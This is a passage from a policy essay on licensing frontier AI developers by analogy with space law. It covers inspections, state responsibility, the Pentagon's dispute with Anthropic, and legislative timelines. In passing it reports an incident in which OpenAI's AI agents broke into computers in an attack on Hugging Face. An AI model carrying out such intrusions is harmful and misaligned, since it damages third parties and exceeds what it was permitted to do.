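An official who licenses a satellite can estimate how likely it is to hit something, but nobody can yet make a comparable estimate for an AI model. Barnett notes that standard tests often miss important abilities and that research into how AI might cause a catastrophe is at an early stage. Many of the people best able to judge a new model work for the company that built it.

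One solution is to put the burden of proof on the developer. Belfield suggests that a company could submit a structured argument that a training run is acceptably safe, as nuclear power plant operators do, and that independent auditors could review it. Barnett would consider placing inspectors permanently with developers, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at power plants.

Space regulators also depend heavily on what applicants tell them, and this usually works. It failed when a lander carried tardigrades to the Moon, partly because the FAA did not ask applicants about living things. An AI regulator would at least need enough expertise to know what to ask.

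State responsibility could help here because a government that had to answer for its developers' break-ins would have more reason to stay informed and pay for good inspectors than one that could blame the company.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A government that can refuse a license can use that power to demand things unrelated to safety. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude models, shows how much pressure a government can put on a developer even without a licensing law.

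Anthropic's terms barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In fall 2025 the Pentagon told the company to allow all lawful uses. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February 2026 to agree. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work. Hegseth warned that the Pentagon might instead use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies, to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions.

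Anthropic refused. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it.

The courts have disagreed about whether this was lawful. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She noted that Hegseth had proposed treating the company as essential to national security days before declaring it a threat. A month later an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority shared Hegseth's concern that an overly restricted model might shut down during a military operation. Judge Lin had found that Anthropic had no backdoor access to its models once the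 Pentagon deployed them.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists as ongoing in November. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, the company argues that the ruling exposes American businesses to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings for the government in three major cases since 2018.

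*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) defends the Pentagon by arguing that it cannot plan operations around a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses. That is a good reason to choose another supplier, which Judge Lin agreed the Pentagon was free to do, but a poor reason to stop contractors from buying Claude for work unrelated to the military.

The government did all this without a licensing law, so rejecting one would not keep developers independent. But a licensing law would give officials more leverage. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business, whereas a company that lost its training license could not build its next model at all. Making the state responsible for everything a developer does would also give officials a better excuse to interfere, because the state could claim the right to control any conduct it must answer for.

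A licensing law could reduce this danger by giving the decision to a civilian regulator, listing the permitted grounds for refusal and letting companies appeal. The US Commerce Department's proposed certificate for space missions would limit refusals to four grounds. A treaty could also bar governments from demanding weaker safeguards as a condition of a license. However, the appeals ruling suggests that American courts may not strictly enforce such limits when officials invoke national security.

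### Answering to other governments

A state can set safety standards through licenses even if no treaty does. But it is responsible to other states only for breaches of international rules, and few of those rules cover AI.

Rules without supervision don't achieve much either. The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons but has no formal inspection system. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) recounts that the Soviet Union secretly developed such weapons until defectors exposed the program. Governments could therefore reasonably start with supervision and add prohibitions as they agree on them. But they would need at least one clear prohibition from the start, such as a ban on entering foreign computers without permission, for state responsibility to have any effect.

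#### The cost to governments

The 1967 bargain was easy for states to accept because it affected hardly any companies. AI developers are now rich, and governments see the developers' models as a source of military and economic power. Barnett expects the companies to lobby against restraint, as they already do against regulation.

Rivalry between the United States and China makes agreement harder still. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Britain's regulator advises satellite companies to apply for a license six months in advance. A wait that long for American AI developers would use up most of their lead unless Chinese developers faced one too. Tran also sees substantial political and economic barriers to any binding agreement on who pays when AI causes harm across borders.

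But each government would gain something from the other's promise. If a Chinese company's agents broke into American computers, Washington could complain to Beijing without proving that Beijing had ordered the attack. Rivals have also accepted intrusive rules before. Wasil and colleagues describe how the START I treaty on nuclear arms let American and Soviet (later Russian) inspectors keep a constant watch at some of each other's facilities. However, Russia stopped inspections under a successor treaty in 2022. Barnett thinks leaders are unlikely to accept similar inspections for AI today, but might if they feared a catastrophe.

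The running costs would be low, because only a few companies can train frontier models and each does so once or twice a year. To encourage countries to join, Belfield proposes that advanced chips be sold only to those that supervise their developers. This could persuade a country that imports its chips, but would do less to persuade the United States, whose companies design most of the advanced ones.

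SpaceX is a partial precedent. Like AI companies, it became rich and strategically important, and the United States did not deny responsibility for it when China complained about Starlink. This suggests that a rule can survive after it becomes burdensome, but the United States accepted Article VI decades before SpaceX existed.

#### The temptation to shield companies

A government that is responsible for a company's conduct may not want anyone to prove what the company did. OpenAI identified the agents in the Hugging Face attack as its own. If that admission had exposed the United States to foreign claims, officials might have pressed the company to stay silent. The Starlink dispute is a mild example from space. The United States defended SpaceX's maneuvers in its reply to China, though it may well have been right to do so.

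Full attribution tempts a government to cover up an incident more than due diligence does, because the government can defend itself only by disputing the facts, not by showing that it investigated and acted. A separate duty to warn affected countries promptly would help under either rule, because a cover-up would itself be a breach.

### Would there be time?

If governments signed an AI treaty in 2027, which would be remarkably fast, and then took as long to pass licensing laws as they did for space, Norway would pass its law in 2029, the United States in 2044, Britain in 2046 and France in 2068.

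Forecasts of AI progress vary too widely to set a single deadline. The heads of several leading AI companies expect systems that match human experts in most intellectual work within a few years. If they are right, only Norway's pace would be fast enough. But when Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, the combined answers gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. On that schedule, legislating at the American or British pace would produce a law just in time, while the French pace would be two decades too slow. The survey predates a great deal of progress, so the same researchers might well give earlier dates now. Serious accidents can also happen long before machines outperform people at everything, as the Hugging Face attack showed.

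Governments probably don't have to be as slow with AI as they were with space. For years there were no private launches to license, and Congress acted two years after the first private American rocket reached space. AI companies already exist, so legislators have a reason to act now. But Congress has been considering how to authorize new kinds of space missions since 2015 and still has not passed a law.

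The EU's AI Act is a more direct comparison. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and the EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models in August 2026. A similar five-year delay would be too long if the company heads are right, but would leave ample time if the 2047 forecast is correct. But even at the slowest rate Barnett cites, the computation needed for a given ability would fall more than 200-fold in five years, so a compute threshold in the first draft would be badly out of date by the time anyone could enforce it.

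A long forecast is therefore not a good reason to wait. Governments cannot easily recover chips once thousands of buyers have them, or recall a model once its developer has published it. Barnett adds that nobody knows in advance how many dispersed chips or published models would be too many.

Governments could do several things before they agree on a treaty:

- They could record who owns large numbers of advanced chips and require new chips to report their location. Barnett also suggests steering small buyers toward renting computing power, which keeps the chips in fewer places.
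- They could require developers to report dangerous abilities and serious incidents, and protect employees who reveal problems.
- They could require notice of large training runs, then a risk assessment, and eventually permission. Belfield compares that last step to the approval a company needs for a rocket launch.
- The United States and China could tell each other where their largest data centers are, which would give both some practice at checking the other's claims.

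Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has drafted a treaty to halt frontier AI development. The chip measures suit that aim best. Barnett acknowledges that close monitoring of training would add less to a system that relied on legal liability or companies' own reports. Incident reports and notice of training would be useful under almost any system, including a purely national one.

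Diplomats could also agree on the wording early, as they did for space, where the non-binding 1963 text supplied nearly all of Article VI. Meanwhile, national legislatures could pass licensing laws that take effect once other countries adopt similar ones. Developers would face no new burden until their foreign competitors did, and it would not take another 17 years to get an American law carrying out the treaty.
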